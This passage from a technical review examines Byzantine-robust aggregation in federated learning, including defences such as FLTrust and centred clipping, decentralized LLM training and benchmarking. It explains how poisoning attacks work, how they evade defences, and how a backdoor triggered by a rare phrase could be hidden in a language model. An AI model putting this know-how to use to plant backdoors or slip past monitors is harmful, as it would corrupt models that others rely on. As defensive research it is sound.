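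An honest majority alone gives a weak guarantee, because every aggregator's coefficient κ* is at least f/(n − 2f), where n and f now refer to the participants in the round. The table applies this bound to the example with 20 malicious participants out of 100. The limit in its second column holds in all 100 rounds with at least 99 per cent probability.

| Drawn per round | Most malicious in any round | κ* is at least |
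|---|---|---|
| 23 | 11 | 11 |
| 50 | 17 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.33 |

Allouah and colleagues found that the benefit of drawing more participants per round eventually levels off. With 1,000 participants, about 20 per cent of them malicious, drawing 200 per round is enough to bring the error within a constant factor of the best possible.

The method does not use worker momentum, because most phones take part too rarely to build up a useful average. If 50 devices out of a million take part in each of 500 rounds, each device takes part 0.025 times on average. Without momentum, part of the error from noise remains, but participants can reduce it by taking several descent steps on their own data before sending an update.

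In smaller groups, the server can store every participant's latest running average and aggregate all n of them in each round, as *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes. The malicious share then stays at f/n, whoever attends. The server shrinks absent participants' stored averages a little each round, at a rate matched to attendance, so that the method behaves on average like ordinary momentum.

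Tests on CIFAR-10 used 25 participants, five of them malicious, with 10 per cent attendance. If participants attend independently, about one round in five has no honest majority. Methods that aggregated only the updates of those present collapsed during the first pass through the data. The new method reached the highest accuracy in most settings but did poorly with some aggregators.

Its convergence theorem requires

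f/n < 1/(60c · (B² + α(1 − p))),

as well as an honest majority overall. Here p is the attendance rate, c the constant from the definition of a (δ, c)-robust aggregator, and α the weight given to a new gradient. With c = 10, B = 0 and p = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 per cent for α = 1 and 18.5 per cent for α = 0.01. Longer runs use a smaller α and so tolerate more attackers. Even so, the malicious share of 20 per cent in the experiment was above both limits.

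*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) accepts that some rounds will have a malicious majority and limits the damage they can do. In most rounds, participants send only the change in their gradient between the previous weights and the current ones. If the loss is smooth, an honest change can't be much longer than a constant times the distance the weights just moved. The server can therefore clip longer changes without affecting honest participants. Even if everyone selected for a round is malicious, they can shift the server's estimate of the gradient only slightly in that round.

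Errors in this estimate would still build up, so in occasional rounds a larger group computes full gradients. Allouah and colleagues object that the method's remaining error is proportional to G² divided by the probability of such a round. If each participant holds 1,000 examples, using one full round in 1,000 keeps the amount of computation moderate, but the error could then be 1,000 times larger than with full participation. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, has since proposed a simpler variant with a smaller remaining error.

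### What a definition for a whole run would have to state

Maric and Abbas suggest, as a starting point, that the total influence of honest participants over a period should exceed that of malicious ones. They leave open how to measure influence. A total also doesn't show when the influence occurred. An attacker who dominates one round near the end could replace a model that honest participants have trained for 1,000 rounds.

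Allouah and colleagues come closer with a version of (f, ε)-resilience that limits the expected squared gradient. To make clear when such a guarantee applies, a definition would also have to specify

- how many participants may be malicious at once and over the whole run, and how often they may change;
- how participants enter a round, and whether attackers can influence this;
- how many rounds there are, and how many gradients a participant computes in each;
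- the probability that the guarantee fails, taken over all rounds together.

In the example, such a statement could assume that at most 20 of 100 registered participants are ever malicious and that the server draws 50 at random in each of 100 rounds. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, no round then has more than 17 malicious participants, and in that case the expected value of ‖∇ℓ(ŵ)‖² is at most ε. The statement has to include the number of rounds, because the probability that some round exceeds the limit of 17 rises from 0.4 per cent with 100 rounds to about 4 per cent with 1,000.

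The certificates based on voting among separately trained models depend only on how many participants are ever malicious, not on the number of rounds.

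## Does testing how an update behaves avoid the conflict?

A participant can test an update by running the resulting model on test data and counting its mistakes, instead of measuring the update's distance from a reference. A model that misreads half of all scans then fails the test, however close its weights are to everyone else's. Raynal and Troncoso see a different problem with this approach. They argue that a participant can judge updates only as well as its data represent the task, and that a participant with data representative enough to judge them well could train a model alone.

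### Why a good judge has little to learn

The theorem covers scores based on how an update behaves, which a participant can compute only on its own sample S of the domain D. According to the theorem, the participant's advantage in judging updates (the R-IND game) is proportional to its advantage in training a near-optimal model from S (the L-EUF game).

The proof sketch rests on a textbook concept, the ε-representative sample. S is ε-representative if, for every model m that the participant could train,

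|loss of m on S − expected loss of m on D| ≤ ε.

If the score is the difference between two losses, each off by at most ε, then R(θ; S) lies within 2ε of the true score R(θ; D). So the participant correctly classifies every update whose true score is more than 2ε from the threshold δ.

The same property makes learning easy. Let m be the model with the lowest loss on S, and m* the best model on D. Then

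loss of m on D ≤ loss of m on S + ε ≤ loss of m* on S + ε ≤ loss of m* on D + 2ε.

The participant gets within 2ε of the best possible loss by training on S alone. Conversely, Raynal and Troncoso argue that a participant who could learn a lot from someone else's data must lack some part of D, and will judge updates badly on that part.

The sketch shows that sufficiently representative data make both tasks easy, but it doesn't show that the two advantages are proportional. Suppose winning the L-EUF game requires a loss so close to the optimum that nobody ever wins. If the advantages were proportional, every participant's advantage in the R-IND game would also be zero. But a hundred labelled digits are enough to detect a model that always predicts "0". The reverse direction has a gap too. If S is not ε-representative, the loss on S is misleading for at least one model, but it's possible that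 nobody ever sends that model.

### The experiments

Raynal and Troncoso tested the relationship with ten participants on MNIST. Nine each held between 5 and 15 per cent of the training images, with all digits mixed. The tenth judged updates using RD-SVM or error-rate rejection, and its data grew in one of two ways. In one series, it started with only zeros and gained one digit at a time until it had the whole training set. In the other, it had a random sample of all digits, which grew from 0.1 per cent of the images to 1 per cent, 10 per cent and eventually all of them. Raynal and Troncoso then compared its verdicts with each update's score on the whole of MNIST, including images that no participant had.

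As the judge's data grew, its verdicts became more accurate and its learning potential shrank, in both series and with both aggregators. The results were similar when the judge was a server. Even a judge with every training image made some mistakes, because the full dataset also contains images outside the training set.

In the series with growing variety, accuracy rose sharply only once the judge had eight digits. A model trained on k of the ten digits can recognise at most about 10k per cent of the images, so the learning potential probably fell by a similar amount with each new digit. If so, accuracy rose as the learning potential fell, but not in proportion.

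The judge accepted 31.5 per cent of the harmful updates with RD-SVM and 36.9 per cent with error-rate rejection when it had a random 10 per cent of the data, the share each of ten equal participants would have. The paper calls these accepted updates false positives, although in security the term usually means harmless items that a detector flags. When the judge had data for only two digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful.

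No participant was attacking in these tests. Raynal and Troncoso expect a real attacker to succeed much more often, because it can design its updates to pass.

The error rates may also make the judge look worse than it was, because they count wrong verdicts without measuring the damage that follows. Suppose an update raises the model's error rate by 0.05 percentage points, and the models with and without it disagree on 1 per cent of images. A judge with 6,000 images, a tenth of the training set, would mistake this update for an improvement about a third of the time, but accepting it would do almost no damage.

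### Testing a model takes less data than training one

The theorem's condition is stronger than a judge needs. An ε-representative sample gives nearly the right loss for every possible model at once, but a judge needs the right result only for the updates it receives.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows how much data one fixed model requires. If a participant tests the model on N random examples that played no part in choosing it, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than t is at most

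2 · exp(−2Nt²).

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, N must be ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 1,060. The formula does not depend on the number of weights, so about 1,060 examples are enough for a model of any size.

Extending this guarantee to every possible model takes far more examples. With only 1,000 weights that can each take two values, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible models, and the same calculation gives about 140,000 examples. Neural networks often learn well from much less data than such bounds require, so the true gap between the data needed for testing and for training is smaller. Still, a hospital with 1,060 labelled scans can check a model that it could not have trained from those scans.

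The same set of test examples can also check many models. For example, twenty participants who each send one update per round will send 10,000 updates over 500 rounds. About 2,900 examples are enough to measure all the resulting error rates to within 5 percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence overall, provided that nobody's updates depend on those examples. If that condition holds, the attacker can choose its updates in any way, because a model that is bad on average is very unlikely to do well on random examples that the attacker knows nothing about.

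Measuring one error rate to within 1 point takes about 26,500 examples, and measuring it to within a tenth of a point takes about 2.6 million. An attacker could therefore send updates that each do too little harm to notice. The participant can limit the total damage by also comparing the current model with one it saved earlier, since a loss of ten points is easy to measure even if it came in a hundred small steps. But this doesn't show how much better the model would have become without the attack.

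If harm means a clear rise in average error, a participant can have a reliable test for it and still have much to learn from others, so the conflict that Raynal and Troncoso describe disappears.

### Harm that the average hides

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive. If a hospital has never treated children, testing on its scans gives no assurance about a model's errors on children.

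Rare cases are a problem even with a random test set. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease. A set of 1,060 scans has a 35 per cent chance of containing no cases, and an update that makes the model miss every case raises the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The hospital could test for this disease separately, but to measure that error rate to within 5 percentage points it would need about 1,060 cases, which would take roughly a million random scans to find. Hospitals with few cases of a disease have the most to learn about it from others but are the least able to check the updates they receive. Raynal and Troncoso's argument therefore mostly holds for rare conditions.

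Attackers design backdoors to leave average error unchanged. *FLTrust* (2020) reports an attack on plain averaging in which 20 of 100 participants taught a digit recogniser to answer "0" whenever an image contained a certain pattern. The model gave the attackers' answer on practically every image with the pattern. Its error rate on ordinary images was 2 per cent, compared with 4 per cent without an attack, so anyone choosing between the two models by average error would have picked the one with the backdoor.

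Reusing a test set creates another weakness, because attackers learn something about it whenever they find out whether an update passed. They can send many variants, build on those that pass, and gradually produce a model that does well on the test examples and badly elsewhere.

Choosing a model by its test result makes it look better than it is, even without an attacker. Suppose 20 models all have a true error rate of 10 per cent, and a server tests each on 100 examples. If their mistakes are unrelated, the lowest measured rate will average about 5 per cent. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, found this error in the convergence proof of Zeno, a 2019 method that scores updates by their loss on a fresh sample in each round. The proof treats the loss on the sample as an unbiased estimate of the next model's true loss, even though the server used that sample to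 choose the model.

Fresh examples in every round prevent attackers from exploiting what they learned in earlier rounds. But at 2,900 examples per round, a run of 500 rounds would use up about 1.5 million.

### Servers with trusted data

In federated learning, the server can judge updates itself if it has clean data. *FLTrust* popularized this idea. Its server collects a small root dataset, for example by paying people to label 100 images. In each round, the server briefly trains the current model on this dataset to produce its own update. A participant's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. The server rescales all updates to the length of its own and averages them, using the trust scores as weights.

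Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0) and three participants send (2, 0), (3, 4) and (−2, 0). Their trust scores are 1, 0.6 and 0, so the third update has no influence. Rescaling turns the first two updates into (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their weighted average is (0.85, 0.3).

Raynal and Troncoso class this method as distance-based, because the server uses its data only to compute a reference and never tests the participants' models. On all six datasets in the original experiments, with 20 per cent of participants malicious and 100 root examples, its error rate under untargeted attacks was at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. One of the attacks was designed specifically against *FLTrust*. On CIFAR-10, that attack raised the error rate to 20 per cent, while the coordinate-wise median reached 82 per cent. A hundred images are far too few to train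 a good classifier for CIFAR-10, so the server needed the participants' updates and still resisted the attacks tested.

The theorem in *FLTrust* is much weaker than these results. It covers any number of malicious participants, but it requires a strongly convex loss and assumes that the root data and all participants' data come from the same source. The remaining error in the weights grows in proportion to √(d/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of root examples. With a million weights and 100 examples, this factor is 100. Reducing it to 1 would take a million examples, which might well be enough for the server to train the model without the participants.

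Six years later, many defences still depend on trusted data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses a root dataset to find its reference direction. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which studies backdoors in network intrusion detection systems, scores participants' models on at least 1,024 clean examples. A company that has already trained a model on its own data can easily obtain such a set. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider keeps 1,000 images from the first stage of training, 100 for each class.

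Elsewhere, clean data may be hard to get. *FL-OA* (2026) argues that needing it limits the use of these defences in practice, and proposes that a third party hold the data and audit the updates. This helps if such a party exists, but everyone then has to trust it. A single root dataset also works poorly when participants have very different data. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) therefore calculates trust scores separately within groups of similar participants.

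### Choosing updates by their loss

Other recent methods test the participants' models directly. *Trial and Trust* calculates how much each gradient, applied on its own, would lower the loss on the server's trial dataset. It ignores gradients that would raise the loss and weights the others by the improvement they bring, smoothed over several rounds. The method needs only one honest participant rather than an honest majority.

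Testing updates on a trial dataset gives a weaker guarantee than the older distance-based approach when attackers are few and participants' data differ. Let V be a limit on the squared distance between any honest participant's gradient and the average gradient. For convex losses, Molodtsov and colleagues prove a bound on the squared gradient that contains the term 3V and another term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the trial dataset. The 3V term stays the same even if everyone is honest, whereas the bound on a good distance-based aggregator's error shrinks with the share of attackers.

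*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) has the server measure the loss of every participant's model, sort the losses into a low group and a high group, and average the models in the low group. The argument for robustness assumes that the loss on the server's data is within the same δ of the true loss for every model. Data that meets this condition is by definition a representative sample, so the server could train a model within 2δ of the optimum without the participants. The guarantee is therefore subject to Raynal and Troncoso's conflict, although the method may work under a weaker assumption in practice.

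In the experiments, five of the ten participants were malicious, and all ten had similar data. When the attackers swapped labels, the method reached 98.4 per cent accuracy on MNIST, while Multi-Krum reached 49.8. But the server scored the models on 4,000 images, which is a lot when each participant trained on 6,000. The method wasn't compared with a model trained only on the server's images, so the results don't show how much the participants improved accuracy.

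The same team's next method, *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), does not assume that participants have similar data. The server starts with the model that has the lowest loss on its trusted data, then adds the next best to the average as long as the loss keeps falling. Accuracy on MNIST stayed near 97 per cent when eight of ten participants were malicious and the participants' data differed mildly, but the method sometimes failed completely when the data were very different. The table shows accuracy in per cent when three of ten participants add random noise to their updates.

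| Dataset | Differences in data | FedGreed | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mild | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| MNIST | Strong | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mild | 87.7 | 87.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Strong | 19.4 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mild | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 10.2 | 23.8 |

Kritharakis and colleagues attribute the failures to the poor performance of honest models. A participant with only one or two kinds of image trains a model that does badly on the server's balanced data, perhaps as badly as one with added noise. The loss then no longer separates honest participants from attackers. An average of several such honest models might do well, but the server ranks them individually. On Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum did far better without any trusted data, although it had the advantage of being given the number of attackers.

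The attackers in both studies acted independently and did not try to pass the loss test. A stronger attacker would train an accurate model with a backdoor. If that model had the lowest loss, *FedGreed* would select it first.

### Training language models with strangers

Several projects now use loss-based scores to train language models over the open internet, with participants whom nobody has vetted. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that pays participants for useful updates. A validator scores an update θ by

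ℓ(w; S) − ℓ(w − βθ; S),

where ℓ(w; S) is the loss of the model with weights w on a random sample S of the training text, and β is a step shorter than the one used in training. A positive score means that the update lowers the loss.

These scores vary widely from round to round, even for a participant whose method doesn't change. Rankings within a round are more consistent, so the validator turns them into a running rating, much as online games rate players. While training a model with 1.2 billion weights, the validator tested five participants per round and combined the updates of the 15 with the best overall scores. It also gave each participant its own portion of text and checked whether the participant's update lowered the loss more on that portion than on other text. A participant who copies someone else's update fails this check over time.

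Gauntlet largely avoids the conflict between judging and learning. Its validator has access to all the training text, so, as the theorem would predict, it doesn't need anyone else's data. The participants contribute computing power rather than private data, and that is enough to make collaboration worthwhile. Raynal and Troncoso mention this kind of efficiency gain only as a hypothetical benefit. Public text also gives the validator fresh test examples in every round. Hospitals can't copy this solution, because they use collaborative learning to avoid sharing their data.

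The same approach has since worked at a much larger scale. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At least 70 participants contributed, each expected to have eight or more high-end graphics processors. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. The rest were not necessarily attackers, because the system keeps spare participants to replace those who drop out.

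Selecting strangers' updates by their effect on the loss evidently didn't prevent ordinary learning. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023, scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the finished model scored 80.6 and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3.

The method is harder to apply when no single computer holds the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) divides the model's layers among participants, so no participant's contribution has its own loss. It proposes to estimate each participant's contribution by sampling different pathways through the network and comparing their losses.

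There is much less evidence about deliberate attacks. In the simulations for Gauntlet, the rating distinguished an ordinary participant from one with twice the usual data and from one who had fallen three steps behind. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape detection, and that one bad update can do damage before the sender's rating falls. To limit this damage, both systems also control the size of each update, so that nobody can dominate a round with an enormous one. Raynal and Troncoso did not test such combinations of distance and behaviour checks, but they doubt that either check can make up for the other's flaws.

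This doubt seems justified for backdoors. A participant could train honestly on its assigned text and also teach the model a hidden response to a rare phrase. Random samples of web text would almost never contain the phrase, so the participant's score would hardly change. With about 17 updates of similar size in each round, the participant would supply roughly 6 per cent of every step as long as its rating stayed high.

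## Does the contest between attacks and defences end?

If the operators of a collaborative learning system learned about hidden responses to rare phrases, they could add a test for them, and the next attacker would look for a trigger that the test misses. Research on robust aggregators has followed the same pattern since 2017. Researchers propose an aggregator, others find an attack that gets past it, and a repair follows.

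### From Krum to a randomised repair

The aggregators of 2017 and 2018, such as Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, assume that a harmful update lies far from the honest ones. Two attacks from 2019, *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation, showed that this assumption was wrong. Their malicious updates stay within the ordinary noise of honest updates and cause damage over many rounds.

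Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, measured how much the attack *A Little Is Enough* depends on repetition. It pushes the model in almost the same direction each round. The cosine of the angle between successive pushes averaged 0.94 without momentum and more than 0.99 with it. When they reversed the push in every second round, the attack distorted each round about as much as before, but the pushes cancelled out and a server using the trimmed mean trained its model normally.

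The 2019 attacks relied on noisy honest updates and on a server that treats each round separately. In 2021 Karimireddy and colleagues removed both advantages by combining worker momentum with centred clipping, which shortens any update that lies too far from the previous round's output. But centred clipping relied on the assumption that attackers would position their updates relative to the current honest average. Such an update is usually some distance from the previous output, so clipping shrinks its malicious part along with the rest.

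But an attacker can also start from the previous output. The server sends out new weights every round, so anyone who knows the step length can work out the vector that changed them. In the attack that Özfatura and colleagues published in 2022, malicious updates stay near the previous output, so clipping barely changes them. Clipping depends only on an update's distance from that output, so the attackers can choose the direction. Momentum helps them keep pushing the same way, because the output then changes slowly from round to round and successive pushes add up. Checking angles would not have exposed the attackers either, because with momentum the malicious updates were closer in direction to the previous output than the honest average was.

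The table shows the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. The 25 participants have similar data, the server uses centred clipping, and honest participants use momentum with a long memory (β = 0.99).

| Malicious among 25 | *A Little Is Enough* | Inner-product manipulation | Attack of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 85.1 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| 3 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 65.9 |
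| 5 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 48.9 |
| 7 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 45.8 |
| 12 | 40.0 | 82.4 | 25.0 |

This collapse does not contradict the proof for centred clipping, which covers at most two malicious participants out of 25, and only if all data come from the same source. It does show that the method is less safe than earlier experiments suggested. When participants' data differed, two attackers lowered accuracy to 51 per cent, while the attacks of 2019 left it at 84 per cent. In these tests the attackers knew the honest participants' updates, but a version that used only the public reference point was also quite effective. Momentum still helped, since five attackers lowered accuracy to 49 per cent with it and to 23 per cent without it.

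Özfatura and colleagues propose a repair that hides the reference point. The server ranks participants by the angle between their updates and the previous output. It then randomly forms small buckets, each with participants from different parts of the ranking. It clips the average of the first bucket around the previous output, uses the result as the centre for the second bucket, and so on. With 25 participants and buckets of three, there are nine centres, and the attackers know only the first in advance.

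In tests by Özfatura and colleagues, the repaired rule fully withstood the new attack and did better than centred clipping against the older ones. The rule assumes that malicious participants end up in different buckets, which the researchers acknowledge may not happen. If malicious updates are spread over the ranking, as can happen with *A Little Is Enough*, several may land in one bucket and reinforce each other. The tests used only attacks older than the repair, and centred clipping had looked safe in tests of the same kind.

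Strong aggregators have gone through a similar sequence, with the HiDRA attack in 2023 and the RandEigen repair in 2025.

### The contest as a game

Suppose a server can choose between two defences, an attacker can choose between two attacks, and the finished model has the following accuracy in per cent.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Defence 2 | 50 | 70 |

If the server uses defence 1, the attacker does best with attack 2, which cuts accuracy to 40. The server then switches to defence 2, which raises accuracy to 70. The attacker returns to attack 1, accuracy falls to 50, and the server goes back to defence 1. Each move helps the side that makes it, but after four moves both sides are back where they started, so the cycle can repeat forever.

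The server can escape by choosing at random. If it uses defence 1 with probability p, the expected accuracy is

- 80p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 30p against attack 1;
- 40p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 30p against attack 2.

The two expected accuracies are equal when p is one third, and the server can then expect 60 whatever the attacker does. No other choice guarantees more, because an attacker who picks between the two attacks with a fair coin limits the expected accuracy to 60 under either defence. This number is called the value of the game. With a fixed defence, the server can guarantee only 50.

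The 60 is an average over many training runs. Accuracy in a single run may be 40, so the average gives little assurance to a hospital that trains only one model. The server must also keep its draw secret while the attacker could still react to it. The fix for centred clipping uses the same idea within a round, since attackers may know the whole procedure but not how the buckets were randomly filled.

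Now suppose somebody discovers attack 3, which reduces accuracy to 55 under defence 1 and 45 under defence 2. The old mixture achieves only 48 against it. The server can raise the guaranteed accuracy to 51.25 by using defence 1 five times out of eight, but no mixture of the two defences restores it to 60.

A newly found attack can lower the value but not raise it, because the attacker is free to ignore the attack. A defence's worst result against the attacks known today is therefore an upper limit on what it can guarantee, and success against any number of known attacks doesn't guarantee success against the next one. Similarly, a new defence can raise the value but not lower it, because the defender is free to ignore it.

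A lower limit requires a proof that covers every possible attack. If a theorem guaranteed an accuracy of at least 45 with one of these defences, the value would lie between 45 and 51.25, and future attacks could lower it by at most about six points.

### Definitions that cover every attacker

Raynal and Troncoso see an exchange of attacks and repairs in research on collaborative learning, as in research on ordinary, centralised machine learning. They want to replace it with a formal definition that covers every attacker. In terms of the game, such a definition fills in every column at once. Analysing whole classes of aggregators also saves work, because the results apply to future members of a class.

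Defining robustness is the only proposed remedy that could end the contest, but someone must also prove that a defence satisfies the definition or that none can. Raynal and Troncoso argue that none can, but their proof sketches have gaps and don't rule out defences that are good but imperfect.

The theorems about closeness to the honest average are positive results that cover all attackers. A correct theorem rules out one kind of harm under stated conditions, but attackers can still look for systems that don't meet those conditions, or for harm that the theorem doesn't cover, such as backdoors. For example, HiDRA exploited a shortcut in the software rather than a flaw in the theory, and the attack on centred clipping did its worst damage outside the conditions of the proof.

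### Tests that flatter a defence or an attack

Khan and colleagues find that the main fault is in how researchers test defences. The 50 defence papers they reviewed relied heavily on MNIST. About half gave all participants similar data, and about 40 per cent relied on simple attacks such as random noise or swapped labels. Only 4 per cent reported how well the model worked for individual participants.

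To show how much these choices matter, Khan and colleagues repeated published tests with 20 per cent of participants malicious. Under the same attack, the trimmed mean lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 on CIFAR-10. How a dataset was divided among participants also made a large difference. On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean kept 75 per cent accuracy under attack when participants held equal amounts of data but different mixes of clothing. It kept only 59 per cent when both the amounts and the mixes varied widely, and a stronger attack reduced this to 51 per cent.

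They also tested FLDetector, a defence that predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and removes participants whose updates stray too far from it. On slightly altered versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it found every attacker and flagged no one else. On FEMNIST, a harder dataset in which each participant holds a real person's handwriting, it found none. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack that took FLDetector's predictions into account, and some attackers escaped detection in every setting but one.

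Other experimental practices make attacks look more dangerous than they are. In about 40 per cent of the papers, participants sent single gradients instead of the result of several local steps, as they do in federated averaging. Training then needs many more rounds, which gives attackers more time. An earlier study reported that an attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96 to 81 per cent over 2,000 such rounds. When Khan and colleagues used federated averaging, accuracy reached 98 per cent in 50 rounds without the attack and 96 per cent with it.

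Many of these problems disappear if everyone uses the same test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences under 15 attacks, with two datasets, two training methods and two degrees of heterogeneity, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table gives the average accuracy (%) under the eight attacks in which participants write their updates directly. Without an attack, the average over all defences was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

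| Aggregator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 |

On MNIST, Krum and Multi-Krum did worse than no defence. FLTrust did best on both datasets, but it requires clean data at the server, and none of the attacks on the list targets it specifically. When participants' data differed, FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80 per cent, while the next best defence reached about 66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences for such data.

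An average over attacks is the wrong measure, though, because it assumes the attacker picks from the list at random. In the two-by-two game both defences average 60, so a benchmark of this kind would rate them equally. An attacker who chooses the more harmful attack would reduce defence 1's score to 40 and defence 2's to 50.

The same benchmark also shows that a strong attack can easily look weak. *A Little Is Enough* lowered the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one point, while random noise lowered it by 21. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the formula that sets the attack's strength, which gave too small a value for this dataset. The average includes defences that noise can easily ruin, and robust rules like Krum cope with noise much better, so the larger drop need not contradict Khan and colleagues' low opinion of simple attacks. Testing a carefully designed aggregator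 only against simple attacks, or against sophisticated attacks at their default strength, therefore reveals little about its robustness.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a software library for such tests. The library's optimised versions of the two attacks from 2019 search for the strength that moves the aggregator's output furthest from the honest average. The library then reports an aggregator's result under the most harmful attack on the list instead of its average result across attacks. In the game, that result would be 40 for defence 1 and 50 for defence 2. In one of the paper's examples, with two attackers and ten honest participants whose data differed greatly, the trimmed mean did well against one optimised attack but poorly against two other attacks.

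The library still favours the defence in two ways. It records the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, even if the model is much worse at the end. Its attacks also maximise the distance in a single round rather than the harm over a whole run. When Özfatura and colleagues reversed the push in every second round, the distance in each round stayed about the same, but the harm vanished. The most damaging attack may therefore look unremarkable in every round, and a search that considers one round at a time could miss it.

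### How much of the worst case reaches practice

Chen and colleagues accept that poisoning is a real threat but argue that idealised tests overstate it. Their simulations of practical conditions have 100 participants, of whom between 1 and 10 per cent are malicious, and the server draws ten participants in each round. Participants differ in their data and computing power, and some lose their connection before sending an update. The attackers don't see honest participants' updates and don't enlarge their own.

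Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. Under ideal conditions, several succeeded in almost every case. Under practical conditions, success often changed from round to round, so they averaged it over the last tenth of training. On Texas100, a dataset of tables, a backdoor triggered by rare inputs worked consistently, while three others were far less successful. On Purchase100, another dataset of tables, one attack reached a high success rate at only one share of malicious participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would notice. Increasing the share of malicious participants did not always make an attack more successful.

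These results offer limited reassurance. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several backdoors still succeeded often, even though at most a tenth of the participants were malicious. The server used plain averaging throughout, so the tests don't measure how well robust aggregators work. They also leave out untargeted attacks, for which Chen and colleagues considered their results incomplete.

One of their arguments also underestimates organised attackers. They calculate that a participant has only a 0.001 per cent chance of taking part in five successive rounds if the server draws a tenth of all participants each time. That is correct for one participant, but a group can take turns. If ten of the 100 participants are malicious, 67 per cent of rounds will include at least one of them, and the chance that five successive rounds all do is about 13 per cent. On average, the group would complete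 such a streak after about 20 rounds.

The evidence is stronger for very large populations. Khan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, with about 300,000 participants and 50 of them in each round. The attack badly damaged the model under plain averaging when 20 per cent of participants were malicious, but had no effect when fewer than 2 per cent were. Two per cent of that population is about 6,000 compromised devices. This supports the sceptics for untargeted attacks on services with many users, but not for a group of ten hospitals, where a single malicious member is already 10 per cent of the participants.

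Evidence from deployed systems is scarce. All these measurements come from simulations, including those in a paper whose title refers to security risks "in the wild". Chen and colleagues document the software that people use to build federated systems. All 14 platforms in their table offer federated averaging, and five offer no other way of combining updates. Three list robust rules. IBM's platform offers Krum, while Alibaba's platform and the academic project Flower offer both Krum and Bulyan. The table doesn't show how many operators switch a robust rule on.

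If few real systems use robust aggregators, attackers have little reason to develop ways around them, and the contest stays mostly in research papers. In that case, the lack of known real-world attacks on an aggregator is weak evidence that it is robust.

### Participants with something to lose

In the game above, the attacker gains whatever the server loses, so the two have nothing to negotiate. Many real participants instead want things such as payment, a good ranking or access to the finished model. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats participants as self-interested players whose behaviour depends on the platform's rules.

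Kim and colleagues distinguish welfare, meaning how well the model serves the people it is for, from the measured scores that determine rewards. A participant may profit from raising the score at the expense of welfare, for example by tuning its updates to a public test set. They define the manipulability of a set of rules as the largest gain in score that a participant can obtain per unit of lost welfare, and the price of gaming as the welfare that everyone loses when a given share of participants behaves this way.

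The operator can influence both through audits, penalties and partly secret tests. Suppose gaming the score earns a participant 10 units per round and the operator audits 5 per cent of participants each round. If an audit always uncovers the manipulation, the penalty must exceed 10/0.05 = 200 units to make gaming unprofitable. Halving the number of audits doubles the necessary penalty. Kim and colleagues also derive an upper threshold, beyond which penalties deter harmless cooperation too. They give a simple procedure for choosing whom to audit on a limited budget, which achieves at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible result. Their simulations and an experiment with Fashion-MNIST agree with the predictions.

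Incentives can reduce the number of attackers, which no aggregator can do. But they work only on participants who value what the platform can take away. A competitor who wants a backdoor in a medical model may be willing to give up the rewards, and a fake account has no reputation to lose. A guarantee against Byzantine participants doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so incentives can supplement it but not replace it.

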